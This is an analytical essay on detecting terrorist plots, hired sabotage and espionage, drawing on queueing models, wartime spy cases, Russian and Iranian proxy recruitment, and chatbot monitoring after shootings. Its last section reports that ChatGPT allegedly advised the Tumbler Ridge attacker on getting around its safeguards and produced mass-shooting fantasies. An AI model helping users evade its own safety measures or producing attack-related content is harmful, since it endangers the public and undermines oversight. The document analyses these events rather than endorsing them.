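*Breaking Al Qaeda Cells* (Farley, 2003) describes a way to measure the damage that arrests do to a cell. Farley treats the cell as a set of points joined by lines and counts how many points the police must remove before the rest splits into separate pieces. The count is one for the group with one man in the middle, and two for ten people in a ring, each in touch with two neighbours. This count has an obvious weakness as a measure of safety, because a piece that already has a weapon and a target can attack without hearing from the others.

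### Finding a group among ordinary contacts

Police with access to contact records see an enormous number of links and want to know which few belong to a hidden group. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (Smith, Senne and colleagues, 2013) judges a search method by the share of the hidden group that it flags and the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, the false alarm rate. Any method can find more of the group by flagging more people overall. The paper derives a method that, under certain assumptions, finds as many members as possible for a given false alarm rate. The method starts from prior information or observations about particular people and uses their contacts to estimate who else belongs to the group.

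Without such a starting point, small groups are very hard to find. Imagine a city of a million people in which everyone has 100 contacts chosen at random. The chance that any two people are in contact is then one in 10,000, and the expected number of foursomes in which everybody knows everybody is

$$\frac{(10^6)^4}{24}\times\left(10^{-4}\right)^6\approx 0.04.$$

Four plotters in regular contact look like any of a city's many thousands of families, football teams and offices in which everybody knows everybody. If people chose their contacts at random, the plotters would be almost the only such foursome in the city, and a computer could pick them out. Smith and colleagues mention a related result, that below a certain size even a fully connected group abruptly becomes undetectable by some standard methods.

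Covert groups also tend to avoid dense contact. During the Algerian war of independence, the rebel commander Yassef Saadi kept his network in separate branches that communicated only with the network's chief, and he stayed for months within 200 yards of the French army commandant's office. The September 11 hijackers met to coordinate and then let most of the links between distant members go dormant. Smith and colleagues think that a group may be easiest to detect during these occasional bursts of contact. They distinguish between searches that start from a suspect and searches for a pattern of behaviour thought to reveal terrorists in general. Pattern searches work badly for rare and varied threats because there are too few cases to establish the pattern, and they can produce an unacceptable number of false alarms. Neither kind of search helps against someone who plots alone, since he has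 no hidden group to find.

### Plots as customers in a queue

Edward Kaplan, a professor of operations research at Yale, treated detecting plots as a staffing problem. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) adapts the mathematics that companies use to decide how many people to hire for call centres. Plots are the customers, and undercover agents or informants are the staff. An agent who finds a plot stays with it until the police break it up. An attack corresponds to a customer who gives up waiting and leaves. Unlike callers, plotters hide from the staff, so agents can be free while plots go undetected.

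New plots begin at an average rate $\alpha$, and each undetected plot turns into an attack at rate $\mu$. Free agents find plots at a rate that depends on how many agents are free, how many plots are undetected and a constant, $\delta$. Each plot that an agent has found comes to an end at rate $\rho$, always before the attack. If $X$ is the number of undetected plots, $Y$ the number of busy agents and $f$ the total number of agents, the system settles down when

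$$\alpha=\mu X+\delta X(f-Y)\quad\text{and}\quad \delta X(f-Y)=\rho Y.$$

Kaplan's example assumes 100 new plots a year, each needing a year to prepare on average, 30 agents who take three months to finish a case, and a $\delta$ of 0.1. Under these assumptions, 40 plots are undetected and 15 agents are busy at any time, and the agents stop 60 of the 100 plots each year.

| Change to the example | Plots stopped out of 100 |
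|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Twice as many agents | 80 |
| Agents finish a case in six weeks instead of three months | 68 |
| Plots take one month to prepare instead of a year | 18 |

Doubling the staff stops only a third more plots, because the agents have fewer left to find. The speed of the plots has a much larger effect. Even 18 is probably too high. Kaplan assumes that the police always stop a plot once an agent has found it, but armed officers were following Sudesh Amman in Streatham when he stabbed two people. The later *Optimal control of a terror queue* (Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) lets the government change the number of agents over time as it weighs the damage from attacks against the cost of preventing them.

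To apply the theory to real plots, Kaplan needed to know how long they last. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) reports his estimate, and his slides, also called *Terror Queues* (2026), explain the method. He identified 35 jihadist plots against the United States in the decade after September 11, 2001. Nobody knows the day a plot begins, so he used court records to find a date before which it had not begun and a later date by which it certainly had. For the Fort Dix plot, these were 3 January 2006, when the men trained with firearms, and 11 August, when one of them scouted the base with an informant and talked about attacking a concentration of soldiers. The 30 plots he could date lasted an average of 270 days.

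A standard result in queueing theory says that the average number of customers in a system is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. Kaplan had 35 plots in 9.8 years, each lasting 270 days, or 0.74 years, which gives

$$\frac{35}{9.8}\times 0.74\approx 2.6$$

plots in progress at any moment. His cautious upper limit is seven. He offers two ways to read such a small number. Perhaps the country was spending too much on a minor threat, or perhaps the threat was minor because of the spending.

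The estimate leaves out plots that never came to light and includes plots the FBI had already infiltrated, so it is not a count of hidden plots. The FBI also affected the average duration, since in a sting its agents partly decide when the plot ends. The five plots that Kaplan couldn't date include a shooting at Los Angeles airport in which a guard killed the gunman. Attackers who act alone and die leave little evidence of when they began planning, so if their plots tend to be short, the average is too long.

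The police stopped 80% of the plots in Kaplan's data. In *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (2015), he assumes that the chance of detecting a plot at any moment is proportional to the chance that the attack happens at that moment, because plotters do more as the attack approaches. Under this assumption, stopping 80% of plots means that detection is always four times as likely as attack. In an article for Oxford University Press, Kaplan weighed the value of lives saved against FBI salaries and calculated that the ideal force was 2,080 agents. In 2004 the FBI had 2,398 agents working on terrorism.

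If detection were always four times as likely as attack, a plot that took a week would be as easy to stop as one that took two years. This contradicts the queue example, in which fast plots mostly succeed, and it doesn't fit the European knife attacks either. It may hold roughly for the mix of plots that Kaplan studied. Most of these involved individuals or small groups, so the 80% detection rate is a useful check on Woo, who estimates that surveillance has a 26% chance of stopping one person and a 60% chance of stopping three. For 80% of lone plotters to be detected, tips, informants and other means would have to catch 73% of those whom surveillance missed. That is plausible, given how often American plots were discovered through tips and informants, but it would mean that surveillance plays a minor role.

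### False alarms

Agents also spend time on people who are not plotting anything, and Kaplan's 2010 paper includes a second version of the model in which fake plots keep them busy. Searching a whole population has the same problem as the checklist of warning signs, because plotters are so rare. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 1,000 plotters, and a computer can classify both plotters and innocent people correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 990 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only 0.2% of the people it flagged would be plotters.

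The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to screening scans for cancer, which expose healthy people to radiation and can do more harm than good if the cancer is rare enough. Here the harm falls on half a million innocent people, and the police have less time for real plotters, as with the extra referrals to Prevent. Feinstein and Kaplan modelled an intelligence agency that divides its resources between collecting and analysing information, and found that harmful queues form when it collects more than it can analyse.

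If everyone on the list took a second test of the same quality, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the list would shrink to 980 plotters and about 5,000 innocent people, so about 16% of those left would be plotters. But if half of the innocent people on the list are there for a lasting reason, such as a job that involves reading extremist websites, a second test that uses the same browsing data will flag them again, and the share of plotters will rise only to 0.4%. Buying a second program that uses the same data is therefore a poor way to improve on the first.

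A tip from the public can act as an independent test because the caller, perhaps a brother or a gun dealer, may have heard a threat or seen a purchase that appears in no database. People also report very few of those they know to the police. Suppose the public reports 30% of plotters and one in 10,000 innocent people, and the police then apply the 99% test only to those reported.

| Method | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Plotters as a share of those left |
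|---|---|---|---|
| One test of everybody | 990 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Two independent tests of everybody | 980 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Tips alone | 300 | 5,000 | 6% |
| Tips, then one test | 297 | 50 | 86% |

Police work on other crimes can also uncover terrorists. Atkinson and Wein modelled a government that investigates both criminal and terrorist networks, then re-examines the criminals it has found to see whether any are terrorists. This can also happen by chance, as when police investigating a burglary find a bomb manual.

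Real tips are much less reliable than those in the table. The FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorism threats between July 2004 and November 2007, according to an official audit cited in Kaplan's slides, and the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism. At the rate in Kaplan's data, about 12 jihadist plots would have begun in that time. Even if the reports included all of them, only about one report in 9,000 concerned such a plot, though counting the other kinds of terrorism the FBI was looking for would improve the ratio somewhat. The country had about 300 million people, or 25 million for each plot, so on the same assumption someone searching the reports was still about 2,800 times as likely to come across a plot as someone choosing people at random.

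If the police test only people who have been reported, they will miss the 700 plotters in the example whom nobody reports, however accurate the test is. To find most of them, the police would have to test everybody, which would again put half a million innocent people on their list.

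## Saboteurs and spies in countries united against an enemy

The example of tips assumed that the public reports 30% of plotters. Where nearly everyone hates the same enemy, the share might be much higher, because a plotter would have fewer sympathetic friends and more neighbours willing to call the police. Countries at war or under attack from abroad are the closest test. Some caught almost every enemy agent, while others have struggled to stop teenagers from setting fires.

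### German agents in Britain

John Masterman chaired the wartime committee that decided what double agents under British control should tell Germany. In *The Double-Cross System*, which he wrote as a secret report in 1945 and published in 1972, he claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Nearly every agent Germany sent to Britain gave himself up or was caught. MI5 persuaded some to work for Britain, and more than a dozen others were tried and executed.

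Masterman was describing his own success, but the evidence for it is unusually good. From 1940 British code-breakers read messages of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, so MI5 often knew which spies were coming and whether the Germans believed the double agents' reports. After the war, British officers questioned Abwehr staff, studied captured files and found no sign of a network they had missed. The best evidence may be that the German army kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Allies landed in Normandy in 1944. Double agents had reported that a huge force was gathering in south-east England to land near Calais. Most of that force did not exist, and one German spy at large in Kent could have discovered that.

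The best-known exception is a Dutchman who called himself Jan Willem Ter Braak. He parachuted into England in November 1940 and lived in Cambridge for about five months before he ran out of money and shot himself in an air-raid shelter. He escaped detection but seems to have achieved nothing.

Most of the others were easy to find. In the autumn of 1940 the Abwehr hurriedly trained a small group to prepare the way for an invasion. Of four men who landed in Kent that September, one spoke no English, and another walked into a pub in the morning and asked for cider, not knowing that it was illegal to serve him at that hour. A stranger in wartime Britain needed an identity card, a ration book and a reason for being there. Once MI5 controlled a few agents, the Abwehr put new arrivals in touch with them, so each capture made the next one easier.

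Some agents also had little loyalty to Germany. Eddie Chapman, an English safe-breaker, had offered to work for the Germans while in prison in occupied Jersey. They parachuted him into England in December 1942 to blow up an aircraft factory. He surrendered, and MI5 staged fake damage at the factory to convince the Abwehr that he had carried out the sabotage.

Reports from the public led to some of the arrests, but many others were false alarms. During the invasion scare of 1940, people reported odd lights, accents and strangers, and the government interned about 27,000 people from enemy countries, many of them Jewish refugees with good reason to hate Hitler.

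Britain was also less united than it looked. From 1942 an MI5 agent, Eric Roberts, posed under the name Jack King as the Gestapo's man in London. British sympathizers with Nazi Germany brought him what they believed were useful secrets, including information about military research. Files that MI5 released in 2014 show that he identified scores of such people, perhaps hundreds. MI5 didn't prosecute them, and they went on believing that they were helping Germany. As with any sting, nobody knows how many would have found a real German to help. But they were willing to help an enemy that was bombing their own cities, and they were harmless mainly because MI5 had reached them first.

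### Betrayed by one of their own

In June 1942 German submarines landed eight men on beaches in New York and Florida, with explosives for attacks on aluminium plants, canals and railways. All eight had lived in the United States, and two were American citizens. A coastguardsman met the first group on the beach within minutes of their landing. Their leader, George Dasch, gave him money to keep quiet, but the coastguardsman went straight to his station and reported them, and the Coast Guard dug up the explosives. By then the men had taken a train to New York City, and the FBI had the explosives but not the men's names.

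Dasch had already decided to turn himself in. He telephoned the FBI in New York, where an agent apparently took him for a crank, so he went to Washington and told his story in person. Within two weeks of the first landing, the FBI had arrested all eight men. Dasch and another man who had cooperated went to prison, and the other six died in the electric chair. The government let the public think the FBI had solved the case by itself.

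An alert stranger did his duty, but that was not enough to find the men. Without Dasch, they would have had time to attempt at least one attack. Family ties helped the saboteurs. One of the Americans, Herbert Haupt, went home to his parents in Chicago, where his father sheltered him and helped him get a job and a car. A court later convicted the father of treason.

### Insiders

While MI5 was controlling the German agents, Anthony Blunt, a member of its own staff, was spying for the Soviet Union. He joined MI5 in 1940 and passed Moscow large numbers of documents, some about the double agents. He belonged to a group of five Cambridge graduates who had begun working for the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Of the other four, Kim Philby rose high in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess entered the Foreign Office, and John Cairncross worked for a time at the code-breaking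 centre at Bletchley Park. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist, gave the Soviets atomic secrets from 1941 to 1949, although MI5 had checked him several times.

They already lived in the country, had no foreign accent to explain, and held jobs that gave them secret papers. A young man's left-wing past was unremarkable in 1940. The country was also not looking for Soviet agents, because its enemy was Germany and, from June 1941, the Soviet Union was an ally. The case is therefore a poor test of what a united public can do against its enemy, but it shows that a security service can be nearly perfect against one kind of agent while failing completely against another.

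The spies were exposed late, and mostly by sources outside Britain. American and British code-breakers working on old Soviet telegrams identified Fuchs and Maclean several years after the war. In 1963 an American, Michael Straight, told the FBI that Blunt had recruited him at Cambridge. The public learned only in 1999 that Melita Norwood, by then 87, had begun passing papers to the Soviets in the 1930s, when she was a secretary at a metals research association. A former KGB archivist had brought her name to the West. She was never prosecuted.

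Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the US Defense Department, studied the same problem over a much longer period. By 2017 she had compiled records on 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. Some got no further than a first approach to someone who turned out to work for the FBI, while others spied for decades. Her 2008 report, which covered the period to 2007, found that two thirds of the American spies active since 1990 had volunteered and that 80% had received no payment. The FBI probably caught many of them before they could be paid.

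The table gives some better-known cases. Like the long terrorist campaigns, the first five are famous largely because they lasted.

| Spy | Secrets went to | Time before arrest | What exposed the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker, US Navy | Soviet Union | About 17 years | His former wife called the FBI |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Soviet Union, then Russia | 9 years | Colleagues compared his bank deposits with his meetings |
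| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Soviet Union, then Russia | About 21 years, with breaks | A former Russian intelligence officer sold his file |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | Cuba | About 16 years | A colleague's suspicion, then secret intelligence |
| Victor Manuel Rocha, diplomat | Cuba | About 40 years | A tip, then an undercover FBI agent |
| Jonathan Toebbe, US Navy engineer | Nobody, though he tried to sell them | About 18 months | The country he had written to told the FBI |

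Toebbe offered secrets to a stranger, as many volunteers do. Montes believed in her cause, took almost no money and had little contact with anybody except her handlers. A saboteur could not fully follow her example, because people notice a fire but may never notice that a document was copied. But a helper who already worked at a power company or an AI laboratory, and only passed on information, would be more like Montes than like an agent who landed by submarine.

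### Ukraine

A remote recruit is someone whom a handler abroad recruits online, often for pay and often without revealing who the handler works for. The Abwehr could not make such offers privately to millions of Britons, but Russian intelligence services can do so in Ukraine, even though almost everyone there knows who the enemy is. Police date the systematic campaign there from early 2024, according to Kravchenko (2026), *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel*. The handlers look in Telegram channels where people seek work, easy money or drugs. They first assign small jobs, such as photographing a building or moving a parcel, and later arson, bombing and murder.

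InternetUA's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових. Як ФСБ вербує підлітків* (2026) reports that the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) counts 365 minors among the people Russia drew into sabotage and terrorism in 2024–2026, or 26.4% of the total. That implies about 1,380 recruits, or one in about 22,000 people if roughly 30 million live in the territory Ukraine controls. The true number is higher because the count leaves out recruits the SBU has not found. Still, Russia seems to have needed help from only a tiny part of a population hostile to it to keep up a campaign of fires and bombs.

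Earlier official figures are similar. The SBU told the Financial Times that it had detained more than 700 recruits since spring 2024, about 175 of them under 18, and that most had known what they were doing (Perepechko, 2025, *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*). An SBU spokesman put the youngest at 13, according to the Ukrainian media institute IMI. The news site 112.ua gives SBU figures of 55% unemployed and 7% previously convicted. Prosecutors had charged only 45 recruited minors since the full-scale invasion began in 2022, and courts had convicted 23 of them. Some of the SBU's 365 may be too young to charge, or may face charges that the prosecutors count elsewhere, but no published explanation accounts for the eightfold gap.

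An analysis by a Ukrainian charity and the prosecutors found that about 80% of the recruits, apparently meaning the minors, acted for money. Факти ICTV's *Підпали, вибухівка і диверсії* (2026) also lists blackmail and wanting company and recognition as motives. Handlers often tell teenagers they are too young to be punished in court, but criminal responsibility for some grave offences begins at 14.

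The enemy's cause can matter little to a saboteur. A 24-year-old man in Kyiv was out of work and looking for jobs on Telegram when he agreed to burn a railway relay cabinet for 8,300 hryvnias (about $200). He then set fire to a volunteer's car for a promised $2,000, which he says he never received. Інтерфакс-Україна's *В Києві до 15 років ув'язнення засудили чоловіка, який підпалив авто волонтера* reports that he told the court he had only wanted to earn money and thought the second fire was the client's private revenge. The court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He had a motive to say this, but it could be true, since the handler had no reason to tell him the purpose of the fires.

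Others may think they are on the right side. In the Kyiv region, handlers used fake accounts to pose as girls and approach two teenage boys. A man claiming to be an SBU officer then told the boys that the girls had been arrested for treason and that the boys could face charges too unless they "helped the investigation". One boy, aged 17, set several trucks on fire, and the SBU says it detained him before the pair could carry out a further task, according to UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region*. The trick relied on the boys' fear of seeming disloyal, so hatred of Russia would not have protected them.

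If the man in Kyiv told the truth, neither he nor the two boys would count as helpers, but the trucks still burned, so the harm the police had to deal with was the same.

### Before the attack or after it

In 2025 Ukrainian police recorded 61 terrorist attacks that Russia had organized through Ukrainians, and they stopped 27 of these (44%) during preparation. They solved 52 of the 61. If those 52 include the 27 stopped attacks, the police solved 25 of the 34 that got past preparation. In the part of 2026 that Kravchenko covers, the police and the SBU registered 31 attacks, solved about 80% of them, and prevented 14. The share prevented is 31% if the 14 are additional to the 31, and 45% if they are included in the 31.

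The SBU claims to have prevented 195 crimes involving explosives between the start of 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to UNN's *Minus 34% of strategic aviation and over 2250 Russian tanks* (2026), an account of the agency's wartime successes. The police's figure of 27 covers a slightly shorter period and a narrower category, but the sevenfold difference suggests that the agencies also disagree about what counts as preventing a crime. The SBU also says it detained most perpetrators before they could do harm, but this claim follows its figures on spy networks and treason suspects, so it may not refer to arsonists.

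In many of the arson cases that the SBU announces, it caught the suspects after a fire. In one operation in Odesa and Mykolaiv, it caught four minors and two 18-year-olds who had burned military pickups and railway equipment, according to the agency. In the Sumy region, the authorities caught a man on his third attempt, after he had received $500 for each of the first two. The court did not accept his claim that an AI had made him do it and relied on evidence that a stranger online had paid him, according to *AI made me do it*. The SBU also catches some suspects before they act, and in January 2026 it reported catching a 16-year-old in the Khmelnytskyi region who was planning to blow up a railway station.

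There are far fewer convictions than arrests of either kind. Ukraine opened 233 sabotage cases in 2025, and its courts convicted 17 people of sabotage that year, seven of them minors, according to 24 Канал's *Вироки замість легких грошей* (2026), which used court records. Trials take time, so the two numbers mostly concern different crimes and can't be used to calculate a conviction rate.

The same court records describe a handler who gained several recruits through one. In May 2024 a teenager in Voznesensk, in southern Ukraine, began painting slogans for pay, and within days he moved on to burning relay cabinets. He brought in acquaintances, one of them under 14, and paid an accomplice 18,000 of the nearly 100,000 hryvnias he earned. American plotters who recruited others did much worse than those who didn't, but this boy set three fires before the case reached court, perhaps because he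 offered his friends money for a quick job and didn't ask them to die for anything.

By late 2026, 285 Ukrainian children had gone to the police with their parents to report that somebody had tried to recruit them, according to Інше ТВ's *Майже 300 дітей повідомили поліції про спроби вербування росіянами* (2026). That is a large number beside the 365 minors whom the SBU says Russia recruited, and it suggests that a united public does come forward. The police say that such reports have prevented attacks. But a handler loses very little when a 15-year-old reports an anonymous account, because he can open another and write to somebody else.

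If Russian charges are true, Russia is not the only country that recruits the other side's children. Russia has detained at least 240 minors over alleged attacks on infrastructure since 2022, the youngest aged 11, according to a count by the independent outlet Mediazona in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026).

### Russian sabotage in the rest of Europe

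The most useful dataset outside Ukraine comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC. Their first count covered 110 acts and attempted acts of sabotage linked to Russia between January 2022 and July 2025. The perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is 19% foiled, not far from the 14.4% for property crimes in the United States.

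The update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), raises the total to 151 incidents by February 2026 but doesn't say how many of them the authorities foiled. It does show how unstable such a share is. Of the 41 new incidents, 29 had taken place in the period that the first count covered, and the researchers had missed them because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. If the authorities foiled none of the 29, the share for the first period falls to

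$$\frac{21}{110+29}\approx 15\%,$$

and if they foiled all of them, it rises to 36%. Fires that nobody has traced to Russia would push it down again. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025, while the dataset has 15 German incidents for the whole four years. Some of the 320 were probably the work of anarchists, thieves or faulty equipment.

The update also describes 172 perpetrators. They differ from the Ukrainian recruits in age and background.

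| | Ukraine, official figures | Rest of Europe, ICCT |
|---|---|---|
| Known recruits | About 1,380 | 172 |
| Under 18 | 22–26% | 6% |
| Previous criminal record | 7% | 26% |
| Clear support for Russia | No figure | 15% |

ICCT found that payment motivated nearly all the recruits, including most of the 26 who openly supported the Kremlin. All but one of these supporters knew whom they were working for, and they did more ambitious jobs for more money than the others. The other recruits included refugees in debt, football hooligans and men whom handlers had found in prison. After one handler's first arsonist failed, the handler offered a bounty in a white supremacist channel and pretended that people of colour lived in the targeted house, so anyone who accepted would have thought he was serving his own cause.

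About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, so few were solitary "disposable" agents. Accomplices should give police more chances to detect a plot, as they do with terrorist groups. But about half of the perpetrators did not live in the country they attacked and left as soon as they had finished, so they had no neighbours there who could notice a change in their behaviour. For example, three men who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 had entered the country for that purpose and went straight back to Belarus.

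Handlers usually started with small jobs, which could be as minor as photographing a warehouse. A policeman who stopped a teenager for doing this would have little reason to hold him. Bigger jobs give police more to find. In October 2025, for example, Polish and Romanian authorities arrested three Ukrainians before two incendiary parcels could burn down a courier company's building in Bucharest.

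### The London warehouse

On 20 March 2024 a fire destroyed part of a warehouse in east London that held equipment bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, organized it. The news agency AP reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, recruited him on Telegram, while ICCT lists him among the believers who approached the Russians themselves. Both accounts can be true, because the Russians still have to accept a volunteer and give him a target.

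Earl had another man find people to light the fire, and some of those who went to the warehouse seem to have known little about Russia's role. Police arrested Earl about three weeks later. On his phone they found plans for further crimes, including the kidnapping of a Russian dissident who owned a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair. In 2025 a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison. A jury also convicted one of his friends of failing to tell the police what he knew about the Mayfair plan.

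The police did not stop the first attack, but catching Earl probably prevented the second. That is a better result than in most lone attacks, where the worst harm is done before anyone is arrested. It depended on Earl being in England. His contacts at Wagner remained free to look for another organizer.

### Attacks on Jewish sites in 2026

Iran has used similar methods. Lecerf and colleagues found that European security services describe its growing use of proxies and criminal networks against Jewish, Israeli and dissident targets. In 2025 British police dealt with more than 20 Iranian-backed plots, including planned assassinations and kidnappings, according to AP. Suspects in proxy plots have been as young as 15.

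CBS News' *A look at the Iran and Russia-linked hybrid attacks* lists 14 such incidents from 2026. A group calling itself Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya (HAYI) claimed ten of them, all between 9 March and 29 April. The first was an explosion at a synagogue in Liège. Later ones included the burning of four Jewish volunteer ambulances in London, petrol bombs thrown at a London synagogue and the stabbing of two Jewish men. Britain has imposed sanctions on HAYI and links it to the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

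The authorities foiled none of the ten, but groups claim attacks that have happened, so a list of claims would leave out any plot the police stopped quietly. The other four entries include a suspected plot against an air base in Gloucestershire that American bombers had used, where police found petrol in vehicles, and an alleged plot against Jews in Manchester for which two Iranians face charges. A claim is also weak evidence of who gave the orders, because anyone can claim a stabbing after reading about it. In July British police were still investigating whether the arson attacks had a link to Iran. By October Ken McCallum of MI5 was describing the arson attacks as part of Iranian aggression and reporting more than 50 arrests in a year.

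Guards and cameras make a synagogue safer from any arsonist, whoever hired him. Hired arsonists are harder to detect in advance, because they may have no record of antisemitism and no interest in Iran. Watching people who express extreme views would miss such an attacker.

### Arresting recruits who can be replaced

The German and Soviet agents were hard to replace. The Abwehr had to find people who could pass as residents, train them and put them ashore, and Soviet intelligence waited years for its Cambridge recruits to reach useful posts. A handler can replace a remote recruit with a few messages and perhaps a few hundred dollars, so an arrest does less to disrupt his work.

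Suppose a handler always has ten recruits, each of whom attempts one attack a month, and the police stop 20% of attempts beforehand. The recruits then complete eight attacks a month. Even if the police catch every successful attacker afterwards, the handler replaces them and the number stays at eight. Stopping 40% of attempts beforehand would cut it to six. If a cell recruits nobody, arrests after the act would soon end its attacks.

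The example assumes that the handler never runs short of recruits, which is too pessimistic. Each arrest may deter somebody who reads about it, and each seized phone may lead to an accomplice or a payment. Long sentences should make the offers less attractive, though the boy in Voznesensk received a suspended sentence and the Kyiv arsonist evidently didn't expect to be caught. But if fear of prison halved the share of people who accept, the handler could recruit as many as before by writing to twice as many people, and an AI in his place could write to far more.

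The recruiter is also very hard to arrest. In June 2026 the SBU named a Russian officer who it says had recruited children in Odesa, two years after catching four of his agents as they tried to burn two military cars, according to Радіо Свобода's *СБУ встановила особу співробітника спецслужб Росії*. In Kropyvnytskyi, in central Ukraine, a court began trying two alleged Russian intelligence officers in their absence, according to *Ukraine*, an article on the legal news site Justice Info. The police could arrest only the teenagers the officers had allegedly hired.

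Police can reach some of the people between the handler and the recruit, such as organizers like Earl and the couriers who move money. In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, who studies illicit finance, points out that cryptocurrency and informal cash services move payments faster than governments can cooperate across borders. She adds that even failed attacks serve Russia by spreading fear and using up police time. A foiled plot can therefore still be worth the few hundred dollars it cost the handler, although stopping it protects the people who would have been in the building.

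## Attack planning found in chatbot conversations

A would-be attacker who needs advice can now ask a chatbot instead of a stranger who may turn out to be an informant. The police lose one kind of lead but may gain another, because the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a record of the conversation. If its staff read the record and call the police, their report serves as an initial lead, much like a call from a shop employee.

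OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT conversations. Software flags conversations that may break its rules. Trained staff read the flagged ones in context and can dismiss the matter, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time. This process can miss a plotter at any step, and in the best-documented case it failed at the last one, notifying the police.

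### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educator at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's software had flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged managers to call the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The managers saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" and closed the account instead.

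Van Rootselaar opened another account. A reporter for the magazine Mother Jones reviewed part of her chat history and writes that ChatGPT gave her advice on getting around its safeguards. She used the new account to ask about building and using guns, uploaded a photo of a gun part she had made, and had ChatGPT produce fantasies about mass shootings. OpenAI says it found this account only after the police identified her as the attacker.

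The stronger evidence was therefore in the account that nobody reviewed. In June she had only talked, but by the autumn she was also making equipment, so a reviewer who had seen both accounts would have had signs of both intent and capability. An undercover officer who grows suspicious of someone keeps talking to him, whereas a company that closes an account no longer sees the person's messages there. Leaving the account open, however, would mean continuing to answer the person's questions.

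OpenAI says that under its current rules it would report her. A report might not have prevented the attack. Officers could have visited her in June 2025, found nothing illegal and closed the file, just as counterterrorism officers closed Axel Rudakubana's three times.

Other companies also held relevant information. Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, of Washington State, for allegedly messaging her daily on Discord during the six months before the attack and giving her advice and money. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, Van Rootselaar was not a lone actor, and another person knew of her plan and told nobody.

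### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones reports that he sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the 12 months before the shooting. Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026) reports more than 13,000 messages exchanged since March 2024. The two counts probably agree, because 6,600 messages with one reply each would make 13,200.

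Ikner also used ChatGPT for coursework and to discuss video games, sports and religion. A year before the attack he asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing could have been justified. A month before it, he asked whether deliberately crashing a car into a petrol pump would count as terrorism. On the morning of the attack he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings in less than three hours, and then asked when the student union was busiest. The shooting began about three minutes after his last question.

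The danger became clearly imminent only that morning. A reviewer would have had a few hours at most to read the messages, work out who and where he was, and get the police to the campus. A looser rule might have flagged him a month earlier, along with many other lonely people who ask about massacres. OpenAI says it identified his account after the attack, but it has not said whether its software ever flagged the account.

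### Evidence to the Southport inquiry

In November 2026 the Southport inquiry questioned Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks. According to HeadTopics, the inquiry heard that OpenAI had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, all concerning credible and imminent attack planning. Fishman said the company had not identified such planning in Van Rootselaar's case and that its process had improved since.

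OpenAI had published the figure on 30 October. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no total for any earlier quarter. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a rough baseline of about 15 to 30 referrals a year in the past. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI now refers 27 to 53 times as many cases. ChatGPT has gained users, but most of an increase that large must come from the new criteria or from closer review.

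OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking police officers and dying himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities.

State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after they received the case, because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. He was released after 54 days in custody because the investigation had taken so long. He had to wear an electronic tag and was banned from contacting his son. Prensa Libre's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* reports that prosecutors had not charged him and that his lawyer says he was talking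 nonsense to a chatbot.

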